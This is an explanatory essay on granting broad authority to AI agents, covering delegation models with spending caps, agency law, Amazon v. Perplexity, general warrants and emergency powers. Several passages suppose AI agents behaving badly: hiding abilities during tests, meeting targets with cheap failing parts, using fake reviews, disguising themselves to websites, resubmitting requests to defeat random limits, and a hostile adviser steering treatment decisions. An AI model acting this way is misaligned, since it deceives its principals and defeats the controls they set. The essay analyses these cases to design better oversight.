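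The model also reduces each decision to one number. Ordering parts involves choosing suppliers, quality, delivery dates and contract terms, and a spending cap leaves all of those open. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economic research on agents with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. For example, paying teachers by test scores can lead them to neglect creative problem-solving. Similarly, the spare-parts agent could meet its target of never running out while staying under the cap by buying cheap parts that soon break. A company could cap each dimension separately, but it would first have to think of them all, which brings back the problem of unforeseen contingencies.

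The cap may also fail at random in some months, leaving the agent to spend whatever it chooses. With b = 0.4, the capped grant is better than a fixed budget only if the cap fails in less than about 10% of months. With b = 0.1, it is much better even if the cap never works, because full discretion is already better than a fixed budget. A company that relies on a cap to make a badly biased agent usable therefore needs much more reliable enforcement than one that uses a cap as a backstop for a good agent.

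### When nobody knows the bias

The company used its knowledge of b to set the cap, but principals rarely know how an AI agent's aims differ from theirs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption of a known bias unrealistic for AI systems. In the model, any consistent tendency to overspend counts as bias, whatever its cause, so a biased agent need not have a secret plan. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda but can still behave in undesirable ways because they are imperfectly aligned.

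Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, analyse AI agents with unknown biases, using the same squared loss. With full discretion, the expected loss is now the mean of b², which equals the square of the mean bias plus its variance. If every possible bias is upward and none is too large, the best cap is:

c = 1 − √(mean of b²)

Suppose the spare-parts agent is equally likely to have no bias or a bias toward overspending by $40,000, so its mean bias is $20,000. If the company knew the bias was exactly $20,000, the expected loss under full discretion would be 0.04 and the best cap would be $80,000. Because the bias is uncertain, the expected loss under full discretion is 0.08, barely less than under a fixed budget. The best cap falls to about $71,700, which gives an expected loss of about 0.044. Uncertainty about the bias therefore calls for a tighter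 cap, but the agent is still worth using.

Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean how precisely the designer knows an agent's bias. The company could safely raise the cap by reducing the mean bias or by learning more about the bias, since both lower the mean of b².

The designer could also test the agent before setting its permissions. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent can hide abilities in a test but cannot fake ones it lacks. In their model, if more capable agents are less biased, testing lets the designer do as well as if it knew each agent's ability and bias. If more capable agents are more biased, testing doesn't help, and the best policy is to give every agent the same permissions.

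A company new to a market may not even know how often each value of θ occurs. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a principal who has no such estimate and judges each set of permissions by its worst case. No fixed set can reduce the worst-case loss below the smaller of b² and 1/4. The cap at 1 − b is no better than full discretion by this standard, because the agent still overspends by b in months when the factory needs little.

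Random limits can do better. For b = 1/2, He and colleagues fix the action at 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise let the agent choose anything between 1/2 and 1, which cuts the worst-case expected loss from 1/4 to 3/16. If the principal knows only the maximum possible bias, the best random rule is the one designed for that maximum. An AI agent could defeat this scheme by resubmitting its request until it got the wider range, so the software would have to hold it to the first draw.

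All these calculations assume that the agent's choice follows θ, apart from a constant excess. A hostile agent could instead use its information to do as much harm as possible, for example by spending the full $90,000 that a cap allows in a month when the factory needs nothing.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies an AI system that advises on medical treatment and may be either fully aligned with its designer or fully opposed. In its example, 40% of patients need a risky treatment. The designer gains 1 for each patient treated correctly and loses 1 for each treated wrongly. Without the system, the designer would treat nobody and score 0. An aligned system with the right data can identify the 40% who need treatment, for an average score of 0.4 per patient. A hostile system with the same data can persuade the designer to treat the other 60%, for an average of −0.6, while its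 report still matches the known overall rate.

Giving the system more information raises the best possible result and lowers the worst. Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many cases the system can influence. If 25% of patients need treatment and the system gets only a fact that separates 1% of patients from the rest, it can cause wrong treatment for at most 1%, but the designer gives up most of the possible gain.

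### Broad freedom within one field

An agent can have wide freedom over spare parts without any authority over payroll. Herrmann and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if the principal, on learning the agent's beliefs and values, would agree with its preferences between any two acts. Few principals could expect that of any agent. Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less, because the agent's better information or greater abilities can outweigh a moderate difference in values.

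This is a reason to give an agent wide discretion over how it pursues a named purpose, but a much weaker reason to give it an open-ended grant. Even within one field, a principal has to consider the acts available to the agent, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. An agent that can do more may get into situations its principal would never have faced, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. The spare-parts agent might start bargaining with suppliers' agents over a three-year contract, when the staff it replaced only ordered from a catalogue. Its record of choosing the right monthly amount would then be poor evidence of how well it negotiates.

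## How does the law of agency treat general and specific authority?

Suppose a person, Ruth, rather than an AI agent, buys the factory's spare parts. Her job is to keep the machines supplied, and her predecessors ordered month by month from a catalogue. Ruth signs a three-year contract with a supplier. The factory's manager would never have agreed to it and wants to get out. The common law of agency, which judges have built up case by case, determines whether the factory has to honour the contract. Under that law, a principal (here, the factory) can give very wide authority in a few words, but the authority has limits even if the grant doesn't mention them.

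### What the agent could reasonably believe

American courts often consult the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of these rules by a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under § 2.01, an agent acts with actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated to her that the principal wants her to do so. The manager's private wishes don't settle the matter, and neither does the literal wording of Ruth's job description. She probably had authority to sign if he once told her to lock in good prices when she could, whatever he secretly thought of long contracts. Without a statement like that, the practice of ordering monthly makes her belief that he wanted her to sign hard to defend, even if it was sincere.

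Actual authority can be express or implied. Under § 2.02, actual authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", a rule the lawyer Wu (2026) quotes in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*. If a machine stops at night, Ruth can pay a courier $200 to bring a part even though nobody mentioned couriers, but she can't sell the machine.

Implied authority depends on the principal's objectives, so a grant that names a purpose can cover situations nobody listed. An employee told to settle what the company owes its suppliers could probably deduct last month's $3,000 overcharge from the next payment.

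Authority can also end without anyone cancelling it. Under § 3.09, it ends once circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If the factory announces that it is closing, Ruth can't keep ordering parts just because nobody told her to stop. Bucci, Caballero and Karp want much the same rule for automated payments, but that rule, unlike a fixed end date, relies on the agent to notice the change.

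### What outsiders may assume

On Monday the manager tells Ruth not to order more than $20,000 of parts at a time. On Tuesday she orders $35,000 of parts from a supplier that has filled orders of that size for years and doesn't know about the new limit. She has no actual authority to place this order, but she has apparent authority. Under § 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Here, the factory gave Ruth the job and paid for her earlier orders, so it must pay for this one too. It can then claim any loss from Ruth, because § 8.09 requires an agent to stay within her actual authority.

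A company is not released from a contract that exceeds its spending cap if suppliers have never heard of the cap. To avoid being bound, it has to publish the cap or have software block the order. Under § 2.06, secret instructions also fail to protect a principal whose agent conceals that she is acting for someone else. This rule is relevant to a company whose AI agent shops without identifying itself.

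Lawyers have traditionally distinguished between a general agent, whom a principal appoints for a continuing series of transactions, and a special agent, appointed for a single one. Ruth is a general agent. A broker whom the factory engages to buy one second-hand lathe is a special agent. "General" refers to continuing service, not breadth, so an employee who only ever pays the electricity bill could be a general agent with very narrow authority. The distinction matters mostly to outsiders. A supplier can assume that a parts buyer has the powers parts buyers usually have, but someone trying to sell the broker a lorry has no such custom to rely on and should ask the factory. A principal that gives someone a continuing role can therefore be responsible for acts it never meant to allow.

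### Loyalty and the right to revoke

An agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the grant, however broad it is. Under the American Law Institute's rules, Ruth can't take a commission from a supplier, or use the factory's money or confidential information for herself or anyone else. The manager can consent to some of this under § 8.06 if Ruth acts in good faith and discloses the facts that would affect his decision. His consent must concern a particular transaction, or a specified type of transaction that he could expect in the ordinary course of her work.

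A clause allowing Ruth to "do whatever she likes" would not meet those conditions. Even the most open-ended grant of authority therefore has one legal purpose, to benefit the principal. That purpose bars the agent from taking a secret commission, but it does not rule out an honest deal that turns out badly.

The principal can also revoke the agent's authority at any time, even if it promised not to, except in special cases such as a power that secures a debt. Revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it, but apparent authority can last longer. If the factory dismisses Ruth on Friday without telling her suppliers, an order she places on Monday may still bind the factory. A company that shuts down an AI agent should likewise tell the businesses that have been taking the agent's orders.

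### Acts that need express words

A power of attorney is a document in which one person (the principal) authorises another (the agent) to manage her affairs, often because she expects to become too ill to do it herself. Many American states have adopted a model statute, the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. The Maine Legislature's *Authority that requires specific grant; grant of general authority* is § 5-931, Maine's version of one of the act's provisions. Under it, a document that grants authority to do "all acts that a principal could do" gives the agent the powers listed in thirteen other sections, on matters such as real property, banking and taxes. These powers cover property the principal acquires later, and where two subjects overlap, the broader authority applies.

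Nine kinds of act fall outside even that grant unless the document expressly includes them. These reserved powers are:

- creating, changing or ending a trust that operates during the principal's lifetime
- making a gift
- creating or changing rights of survivorship, under which a surviving co-owner takes the whole property
- naming or changing a beneficiary, for example of a life insurance policy
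- delegating the agent's authority to someone else
- giving up the principal's right to benefit from a joint and survivor annuity
- exercising powers that the principal holds as a fiduciary, such as a trustee, if she is allowed to delegate them
- disclaiming property, such as an inheritance
- controlling the content of the principal's electronic communications.

Six of the nine powers (those on trusts, gifts, survivorship, beneficiaries, annuities and disclaimers) can pass the principal's wealth to someone else for nothing, now or when she dies. Ordinary management mostly involves exchanging things of similar value, so anyone who reads the accounts can spot a bad deal, but a gift has no fair price to check it against. The delegation and fiduciary powers depend on whom somebody chose to trust. Private messages can't become private again once an agent discloses them.

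In all nine, being good at managing money does little to help an agent know what the principal wants. An honest agent can work out that she wants the heating bill paid, but not which of her nieces should inherit the house. A test of reasonable belief works badly for such questions, and the statute requires express words instead. Software grants could do the same.

Unless the document provides otherwise, Maine also bars agents from giving themselves, or anyone they must support, an interest in the principal's property, even under an expressly granted power. But the rule exempts agents who are the principal's ancestors, descendants, spouse or domestic partner, and they may have the most opportunity to enrich themselves. It doesn't stop a son with an express power to make gifts from making one to himself, although he still owes a duty of loyalty and a separate section restricts gifts.

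It is hard to know how often agents abuse these powers. A power of attorney can remain in force after the principal loses her mental capacity, when she may be unable to notice or report a theft, so recorded cases probably understate the problem. The reserved powers show that legislators took the danger seriously, but not how common it is. They also do not prevent the simplest kind of theft, since an agent with general authority over a bank account can empty it without calling any withdrawal a gift.

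### Can anyone sue, shame or dismiss an AI agent?

Legal agency is a relationship between persons who both agree to it, so an AI agent is not an agent in the strict legal sense. Wu quotes the traditional view that computer programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Courts can still use agency law's test of reasonable belief by asking what a sensible person would have understood from the same instructions.

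*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Kolt asks whether the agent may use any platform, when it has to report back or seek consent, and whether it may hand work to other agents. A human agent would understand without being told that the instruction doesn't cover fake reviews, but an AI agent that pursues only the measurable goal might not.

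The rules on delegation and loyalty are also hard to apply to AI agents. AutoGPT, an early AI agent that Kolt describes, could create subagents. A human agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, but AutoGPT had no way to bear that responsibility. An AI agent also can't keep a secret commission for itself, but the company that built it could take payments from sellers and train the agent to prefer them.

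Kolt argues that the usual remedies for these problems, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Principals could then have less reason to give such agents wide authority, since they tolerate it in human agents partly because people can sue, shame or dismiss an agent who misuses it. Even with humans, these sanctions are only part of the explanation. A lawsuit would recover little from a bookkeeper who has taken and spent $400,000 and has $60,000 in savings, and many bookkeepers are honest for reasons unrelated to lawsuits.

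Powers of attorney suggest that sanctions do matter, though. A principal who has lost capacity can't dismiss her agent or easily sue him, and this is where legislators have excluded the most dangerous acts from general grants of authority.

Dismissal carries over to AI agents best. A company can cancel an agent's credentials at once, without notice or severance pay, provided it knows which agents it is running. Kolt quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's warning that agents nobody can identify or switch off may end up like "space junk". But dismissal only stops further harm, and there is little reason to expect the threat of it to deter an AI agent as it deters a person who needs the income.

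Only the people and companies behind an AI agent can be shamed or sued. When Air Canada's customer-service software promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to offer, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation rather than under agency law. An AI company usually has far more money and reputation to lose than a bookkeeper. However, it may be unable to predict what its agent will do in a particular case, and a fault in one model can harm all its customers at once. Replacing human agents with AI agents can therefore weaken deterrence more than compensation, so relying on sanctions alone is riskier when giving wide authority to an AI agent than to a human.

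In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) think it is a mistake to discipline software like a person. They treat agency law as a "specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and look for ways to meet it through engineering. They rely heavily on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program asks another to do something. A pizza chain's API could refuse an order for a thousand pizzas, whatever led the agent to place it. They consider such controls arguably stronger than the law's hold over a human agent. They also find that computer science research on aligning AI with human values has omitted loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want to add them.

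Both articles accept that sanctions designed for people fit software badly. Kolt concludes that governing AI agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure, including rules on liability. Desai and Riedl are more confident that existing controls and steadily better alignment will be enough. Their argument is strong where an agent acts through a restricted API. It is weaker for agents such as OpenAI's Operator. Kolt explains that Operator types and clicks in a web browser much as a person does, so it can use whatever a website offers human customers. An API also can't easily detect disloyalty. In one of Desai and Riedl's examples, software sells a firm's product for half its value. A sales system with no minimum price would accept that order.

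### What the principal has no right to give

A principal can't give an agent rights that belong to someone else. A tenant, for example, can't authorise anyone to sell the landlord's flat. In Maine, even an express grant of a reserved power fails if another agreement governing the property forbids the act. The limit is harder to apply to online accounts, because a customer has a right to use her account, but the account is on a company's computers and is subject to that company's terms.

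*Amazon v. Perplexity* tests this limit. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against accessing computers without authorisation. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred the assistant from Amazon while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", Courthouse News reported. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on an earlier case, *Power Ventures*. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a rival social network that collected data from Facebook needed permission from both Facebook and its users.

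The Ninth Circuit lifted Chesney's order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, quotes their description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges ruled this way partly because the assistant worked through a browser on the user's own computer and Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. They left open whether a provider with more control over its agent might count as accessing a website itself.

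Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court declined on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its complaint. In the latest ruling, a federal judge in California dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, as *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December. No court has yet decided the case on the merits.

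Wu accepts the result of the August ruling but rejects a test that depends on where the software runs. Many agents now run on their providers' servers, so under such a test the same purchase could be lawful or a federal crime depending on which machine sent the request. Wu proposes that courts presume a provider has its user's authorisation while its agent is carrying out the user's task. The website could rebut the presumption by showing that the provider had used the session for its own purposes. The proposal follows the old rule that an employer is liable for what a servant does on the employer's errand, but not for what he does on business of his own.

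Wu cites *Van Buren* as precedent. In that case, a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate, and the US Supreme Court held that he had not broken the CFAA because he was entitled to search the database, though not for that purpose. Wu infers that a customer entitled to enter Amazon's site doesn't become an intruder by using a tool Amazon dislikes. But his exception depends on the provider's purpose, and under *Van Buren*, purpose is irrelevant to whether access is authorised. Wu avoids a direct conflict by considering purpose earlier, when deciding who accessed the computer, but a court may not accept this.

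Amazon argues that a shop should be able to refuse AI agents. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's reasons. A spokesperson said that apps offering to buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part, and compared them to food delivery apps that take orders for restaurants. Amazon also complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords.

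The restaurant comparison supports a right to turn business away, but it doesn't show that ignoring a refusal is hacking. Wu would let Amazon enforce its terms as a contract, close customers' accounts and block software. He also points out that Amazon's own agent buys from other retailers' sites. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is harder to answer. Wu excuses Perplexity's alleged disguising of its assistant because the assistant was still doing what users asked. But a shop has to recognise an agent to refuse it, so the remedies he leaves to Amazon won't work if agents disguise themselves.

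The presumption also gives providers more room to pursue their own projects as users' instructions become broader. If a customer asks an agent to buy a particular toaster and it spends a month recording the prices of ten thousand products, the provider is plainly using it for something else. If she instead told the agent to "manage my household shopping", the provider can say that the agent was watching prices for her, and Amazon would struggle to disprove this.

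## Why did the law turn against general search warrants?

A search warrant allows officers to enter private premises and look for evidence or illegal goods. A general warrant lets the officers decide whom to search, where to look or what to take. English judges ruled against several general warrants in the 1760s, and Americans banned them in 1791 through the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. By then, officers in England and America had used them to search people without giving a reason beforehand or having to justify the search afterwards.

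### A standing permission to search any house

Customs officers in colonial Boston held a type of general warrant called a writ of assistance. According to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Legal Papers of John Adams, volume 2*, it let the holder enter any house by day, with a constable or other officer, and search for smuggled goods without first going to a court. It stayed valid until six months after the death of the monarch who issued it.

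In *Thomas Hutchinson's Draft of a Writ of Assistance* (1761), the chief justice of Massachusetts named Charles Paxton as the holder and stated the purpose as finding prohibited goods and goods on which duty had not been paid. Paxton could search ships at any hour and buildings by day. The draft listed no addresses and had no end date. It covered any place where such goods were hidden or "suspected to be concealed", without specifying who had to suspect it or why. It also ordered every royal subject in the province to help Paxton.

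The writ was formally purpose-specific, so Paxton had no right to search a house for stolen silver. But nobody had to agree beforehand that he had grounds to suspect smuggling, and the stated purpose therefore did little to restrain him.

Parliament may never have meant to create so wide a power. A 1660 statute allowed a search for particular goods only after someone swore that those goods had entered the country illegally. A 1662 statute mentioned the writ of assistance without defining it. The Exchequer, the royal revenue court, came to treat the writ as a general standing warrant. Much of the writ's breadth therefore came from officials filling a gap in the wording.

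In England, other controls made up for that breadth. Senior customs officers kept the writs and usually released them only on the evidence a magistrate would have required for a search of one named house. An officer who found nothing was liable for trespass, even if he had good reason to look. The Massachusetts Historical Society thinks these controls probably prevented abuse. Oxenbridge Thacher, a lawyer for Boston's merchants, argued that the Massachusetts court lacked many of the powers the Exchequer used to control its officers.

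### Otis's argument

George II died in October 1760, so the officers needed new writs within six months. The merchants took the opportunity to object, and the two sides argued the case before the Superior Court in February 1761. The fullest record is *Adams' "Abstract of the Argument"*, a reconstruction that John Adams, then a young lawyer, probably wrote up that spring. It survives only in other people's copies.

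James Otis, who also spoke for the merchants, objected that the writ let its holder enter any house at will, and that even the servants of customs officers could use it. He called it perpetual, which was an exaggeration because it lapsed after the monarch's death. It also had no "return", meaning that the holder never had to report to a court on what he had done. Officers passed writs to one another. A Mr Pew, for example, had signed his over to his successor, Mr Ware, so no judge had considered whether Ware was fit to hold it.

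Otis told the court that a magistrate, Justice Wally, had summoned Ware for swearing or breaking the Sabbath laws. When the hearing ended, Ware said he would show Wally "a little of my power". He searched the magistrate's house for smuggled goods from attic to cellar, and then the constable's. The anecdote illustrates how easily someone could use a customs power for revenge, though an advocate's story can't establish how often officers abused their writs.

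Otis accepted special writs, for which an officer had to swear that he suspected goods were in a particular house. He thought a writ should end once it had served its purpose. He also argued that an act of Parliament authorising general writs would be void, which went against the usual English view that Parliament could make any law.

Jeremiah Gridley, for the Crown, conceded that the writs took away some of the ordinary privileges of Englishmen, but argued that the need for revenue, which paid for the army and navy, justified it. According to *Adams' Minutes of the Argument*, the notes Adams took in court, Gridley added that constables already seized people's goods for unpaid local taxes, which he considered a worse intrusion. He could also have pointed out that a smuggler might move a cargo while an officer looked for a magistrate.

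Otis lost the case. The judges paused it to check the Exchequer's practice, learned that the Exchequer issued general writs freely, and ruled unanimously for the Crown in November. Paxton received his writ on 2 December. Adams later claimed that American independence was born in that courtroom. The Massachusetts Historical Society finds exaggerations in his account and gives more weight to the years after 1767, when customs officers renewed their efforts to obtain writs and met widespread resistance.

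### Wilkes and Entick

The English cases were about political writing. In 1763, Lord Halifax, a secretary of state, ordered four royal messengers to find whoever had written, printed and published issue 45 of *The North Briton*, arrest them and seize their papers. He named no suspects. The anonymous publisher was John Wilkes, a member of Parliament. As Justice Potter Stewart recounts in the US Supreme Court decision *Stanford v. Texas* (1965), the Court of Common Pleas called this "a ridiculous warrant against the whole English nation" and awarded Wilkes damages.

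Halifax had issued a narrower warrant against John Entick, who wrote for another critical paper, *The Monitor*. The warrant named Entick and *The Monitor*, but it covered all his books and papers. In November 1762, Nathan Carrington and three other messengers spent four hours breaking open locks in Entick's house and took 100 charts and 100 pamphlets. Entick sued them for trespass, and they replied that the warrant made the search lawful.

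Lord Camden, the chief justice of the Common Pleas, ruled for Entick in 1765. He found nothing in statute or earlier cases that allowed a secretary of state to issue such a warrant, so the messengers were ordinary trespassers. He also objected that they had taken Entick's private papers before any court had found the publication criminal.

The court therefore decided *Entick v Carrington* on the ground that Halifax had no power to authorise the search. Parliament could still have given him that power. In the leading judgment on the Wilkes warrants, Lord Mansfield distinguished them from writs of assistance because Parliament had authorised the writs. The English rulings would not have helped the merchants of Boston, who needed a rule that bound the legislature as well.

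### The Fourth Amendment's answer

The Fourth Amendment supplied that rule. It bans unreasonable searches and sets conditions for every warrant, and Congress can't remove these limits by passing an ordinary law.

| Requirement | Meaning | Abuse it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral issuer | A magistrate outside the investigation decides | Halifax issuing warrants against the government's critics; Ware choosing his own targets |
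| Probable cause | There is a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime, or illegal goods, in that place | Searches out of spite or on a hunch |
| Oath or affirmation | Someone swears to the facts | Searches based on rumours that nobody has to stand behind |
| Named place | The warrant identifies the premises | A writ good for any house in the province |
| Named persons or things | The warrant identifies whom or what officers may seize | Arrests of unnamed suspects; the removal of all Entick's papers |

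Judges later added the requirement that a neutral official issue the warrant, for example in *Johnson v. United States* (1948). It isn't in the Amendment's text. The requirements also depend on one another. A magistrate can't judge whether there is cause to search a house without knowing which house it is, and an officer who has sworn to facts about one house can't use the same oath to enter the next.

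The Amendment does not cover two of Otis's complaints, that the writs lasted too long and that nobody had to report back. Federal court rules now give officers at most 14 days to carry out an ordinary search warrant and require them to return it with a list of what they took.

### How exact must a warrant be?

In December 1963, officers in San Antonio, Texas, searched the home of John Stanford, who ran a mail-order book business there. Their warrant gave his address, cited state laws against the Communist Party, and ordered them to take books, records, pamphlets and other written material "concerning the Communist Party of Texas". They spent more than four hours collecting some 2,000 items, including Stanford's marriage certificate and works by Pope John XXIII and Hugo Black, a serving Supreme Court justice. They found no party records or membership lists.

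The Supreme Court held that this was a general warrant. Even assuming that the officers had probable cause and had specified the offence well enough, it rejected the description of what they could take. Stewart quoted an earlier ruling that "nothing is left to the discretion of the officer executing the warrant". No wording can fully achieve that, because an officer must always decide whether an object fits the description. But a description such as "membership lists" leaves much less to decide than "concerning the Communist Party", and someone else can check the decision afterwards.

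The required precision also depends on what the officers are looking for, because taking a bookseller's stock out of dislike for its politics does more damage than taking the wrong crate of whisky. Stewart demanded "the most scrupulous exactitude" when officers seize books for the ideas in them. He left open whether equally loose wording would be acceptable for weapons, narcotics or cases of whisky.

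### Searching everyone's records at once

Searching a house takes officers time that they can't spend searching others, so a shortage of officers protects most people even when the law allows broad searches. Software removes much of that protection because one query can cover millions of people and include events from before anyone was under suspicion.

Police use a geofence warrant to require a technology company to identify phones that were near a crime scene. Google received its first in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Its Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, sometimes to within 20 metres, and over 500 million people had switched it on.

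The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned the robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in May 2019. Police had seen on camera that the robber seemed to be using a phone, but they had no suspect. A magistrate issued a warrant with three steps:

1. Google supplied anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during a one-hour period. There were 19 users.
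2. Officers chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including movements outside the circle.
3. Officers chose three of the nine, and Google supplied their names. One was Okello Chatrie.

On 29 June 2026, the Court held that the police conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment when they obtained Chatrie's location data. Six of the nine justices agreed on that result, one of them for different reasons. The Court left the warrant's validity to the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that had heard the case, which must decide whether each step met the requirements of particularity and probable cause.

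Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have gone further and rejected at least the second and third steps. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list", with no criteria for doing so. The officers first asked for the additional data and account details of all 19 users, and cut the list only because Google insisted. The records of three of the nine users showed trips to places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

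The first step raises a different problem, because it is unclear what place the police are searching. The warrant names the place exactly if it is the circle around the credit union, but if it is Google's database, the search covers everyone in it. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took the second view in *United States v. Smith* (2024). It reasoned that Google had to search all 592 million accounts, with no named suspect, to find the few that matched, and concluded that geofence warrants are general warrants and always unconstitutional. The government argued in Chatrie's case that its warrant sought particular information that Google probably had.

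The Fifth Circuit's view would rule out even a request for one minute of data from an empty field, while under the government's view the size of the database hardly matters. It helps to treat what software reads and what people receive as separate intrusions. Google's program may have checked hundreds of millions of accounts, but the police received data on 19 people. A rule written for houses hardly needs this distinction, because an officer who looks through a room learns what is in it.

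Courts can still admit evidence from a search that violated the Fourth Amendment. The trial court in *Chatrie* found that the warrant plainly violated the amendment, but it admitted the evidence because the officers had reasonably relied on the magistrate's approval. The Fifth Circuit did much the same in *Smith*. The U.S. Supreme Court left the Fourth Circuit to reconsider whether this good-faith exception applies in *Chatrie*.

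### What exactness costs

Courts have made exceptions to the warrant requirement because getting a warrant can take too long or be poorly suited to the work. Officers may search without a warrant in an emergency, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted that its ruling in *Chatrie* casts no doubt on emergency geofence searches. In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito mentions inspections of closely regulated businesses. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court allowed warrantless inspections under a regulatory scheme meant to combat car theft. An inspector on a routine visit usually has no reason to suspect the business, so requiring individual suspicion would stop most inspections.

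Britain still has the writ of assistance, a standing permission to search, but places conditions on each use. A customs officer can hold a writ until six months after the end of the reign in which it was issued. To use it, the officer must have reasonable grounds to suspect that goods liable to seizure are on the premises, and that someone will probably remove or destroy them before the officer can get a warrant. Canada repealed its writs in 1985, after an Ontario court found them unconstitutional.

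### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

A warrant protects people against the state when they have not agreed to a search, whereas the limits on a grant to an AI agent mainly protect the principal, who chose to make the grant. A company that tells an agent to "manage our payments" is risking its own money, and the history of general warrants is no reason to stop it from accepting that risk.

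The comparison with general warrants is closer when an agent can reach other people's information. Suppose an employer gives an agent permanent access to all staff messages to look for misconduct. Like Paxton's writ, the permission has a purpose, but it doesn't limit whose messages the agent may open or require a reason for opening them. An employer has less power over people than a state does, and employees can leave, but they may never have agreed to the search and may not know about it.

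The requirement to name places and things carries over best, because software can check a folder or an account number more reliably than an officer's good faith. Stanford's case shows the risk of naming them too vaguely. Permission to read "anything concerning supplier payments" lets the agent decide what qualifies, while a list of folders does not. Expiry dates and reports on what the agent opened are also easy to adopt.

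A company spending its own money doesn't need a neutral issuer. A neutral issuer matters more when other people's records are exposed, and then the manager who wants the search shouldn't be the only person to approve it. Either way, an agent shouldn't be able to widen its own grant. The second step in Chatrie's case shouldn't be copied, because it let the searchers choose, without any criteria, whom to examine more closely.

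Probable cause makes no sense for most of an agent's work, because nobody needs to suspect a supplier of anything before paying it. A weaker requirement, that the agent have a reason for opening the particular record, would still be useful. But an oath wouldn't support that reason, because an AI agent doesn't risk prosecution for lying as an officer does. A language model can also produce a plausible reason for opening any file, so the reason has to rest on something the agent can't write for itself, such as an invoice that a member of staff has approved.

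An ordinary warrant covers a single search, but an accounts-payable agent may make hundreds of payments a month, too many for a person to approve one by one. Britain's modern writ of assistance is a better model for recurring work, because an officer holds it for years but must meet its conditions for each search.

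## What happened when governments granted broad emergency and war powers?

In wars and emergencies, lawmakers have often given governments far more authority than a general warrant gave a customs officer. The table lists the terms of five such grants. The last is a letter of marque, which licensed a private ship to capture enemy ships.

| Grant | Stated purpose | Limits | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship, before 201 BC | One named task | That task only | When the task was done, or after six months |
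| Sulla's dictatorship, 82 BC | Writing laws and restoring the republic | Almost none | No date |
| German Enabling Act, 1933 | Relieving "the distress of people and Reich" | No interference with the two chambers of parliament as institutions or with the president's powers | 1 April 1937, or a change of government |
| US Authorization for Use of Military Force, 2001 | Preventing more terrorism by those behind the attacks of 11 September | Force only against those the president determines were responsible, or who harboured them | No date |
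| American letter of marque, 1812 | Capturing British ships and goods | A bond, written instructions and a court ruling on each capture | Whenever the president revoked it |

### The Roman dictatorship

Two consuls normally shared the highest office in the Roman Republic. When neither could handle a problem, one of them could name a dictator, who outranked every other official, but only for a particular task. He might lead an army, hold elections, or hammer a nail into a temple wall as a religious rite against plague.

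The historian Livy describes a dictator who tried to go beyond his assigned task. In 363 BC, Lucius Manlius was made dictator to perform the nail ceremony, but he began conscripting men for a war against the Hernici, a neighbouring people. The tribunes, who were elected by the common people and could veto other officials, all opposed him, and he resigned. One of them later prosecuted him. In 216 BC, after Hannibal's victories had killed many senators, Marcus Fabius Buteo became dictator to fill the empty seats. According to Livy, he chose 177 new senators and resigned at once. Livy wrote more than three centuries after Manlius and about two after Buteo, and he admired the old Romans, so he may have embellished the details.

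The Romans stopped naming dictators after 202 BC. Sulla revived the title 120 years later, when he had won a civil war and his army controlled Rome. The law that appointed him also approved what he had already done, including his proscriptions, which were published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. Sulla gave up the office within about three years, after rewriting much of the constitution.

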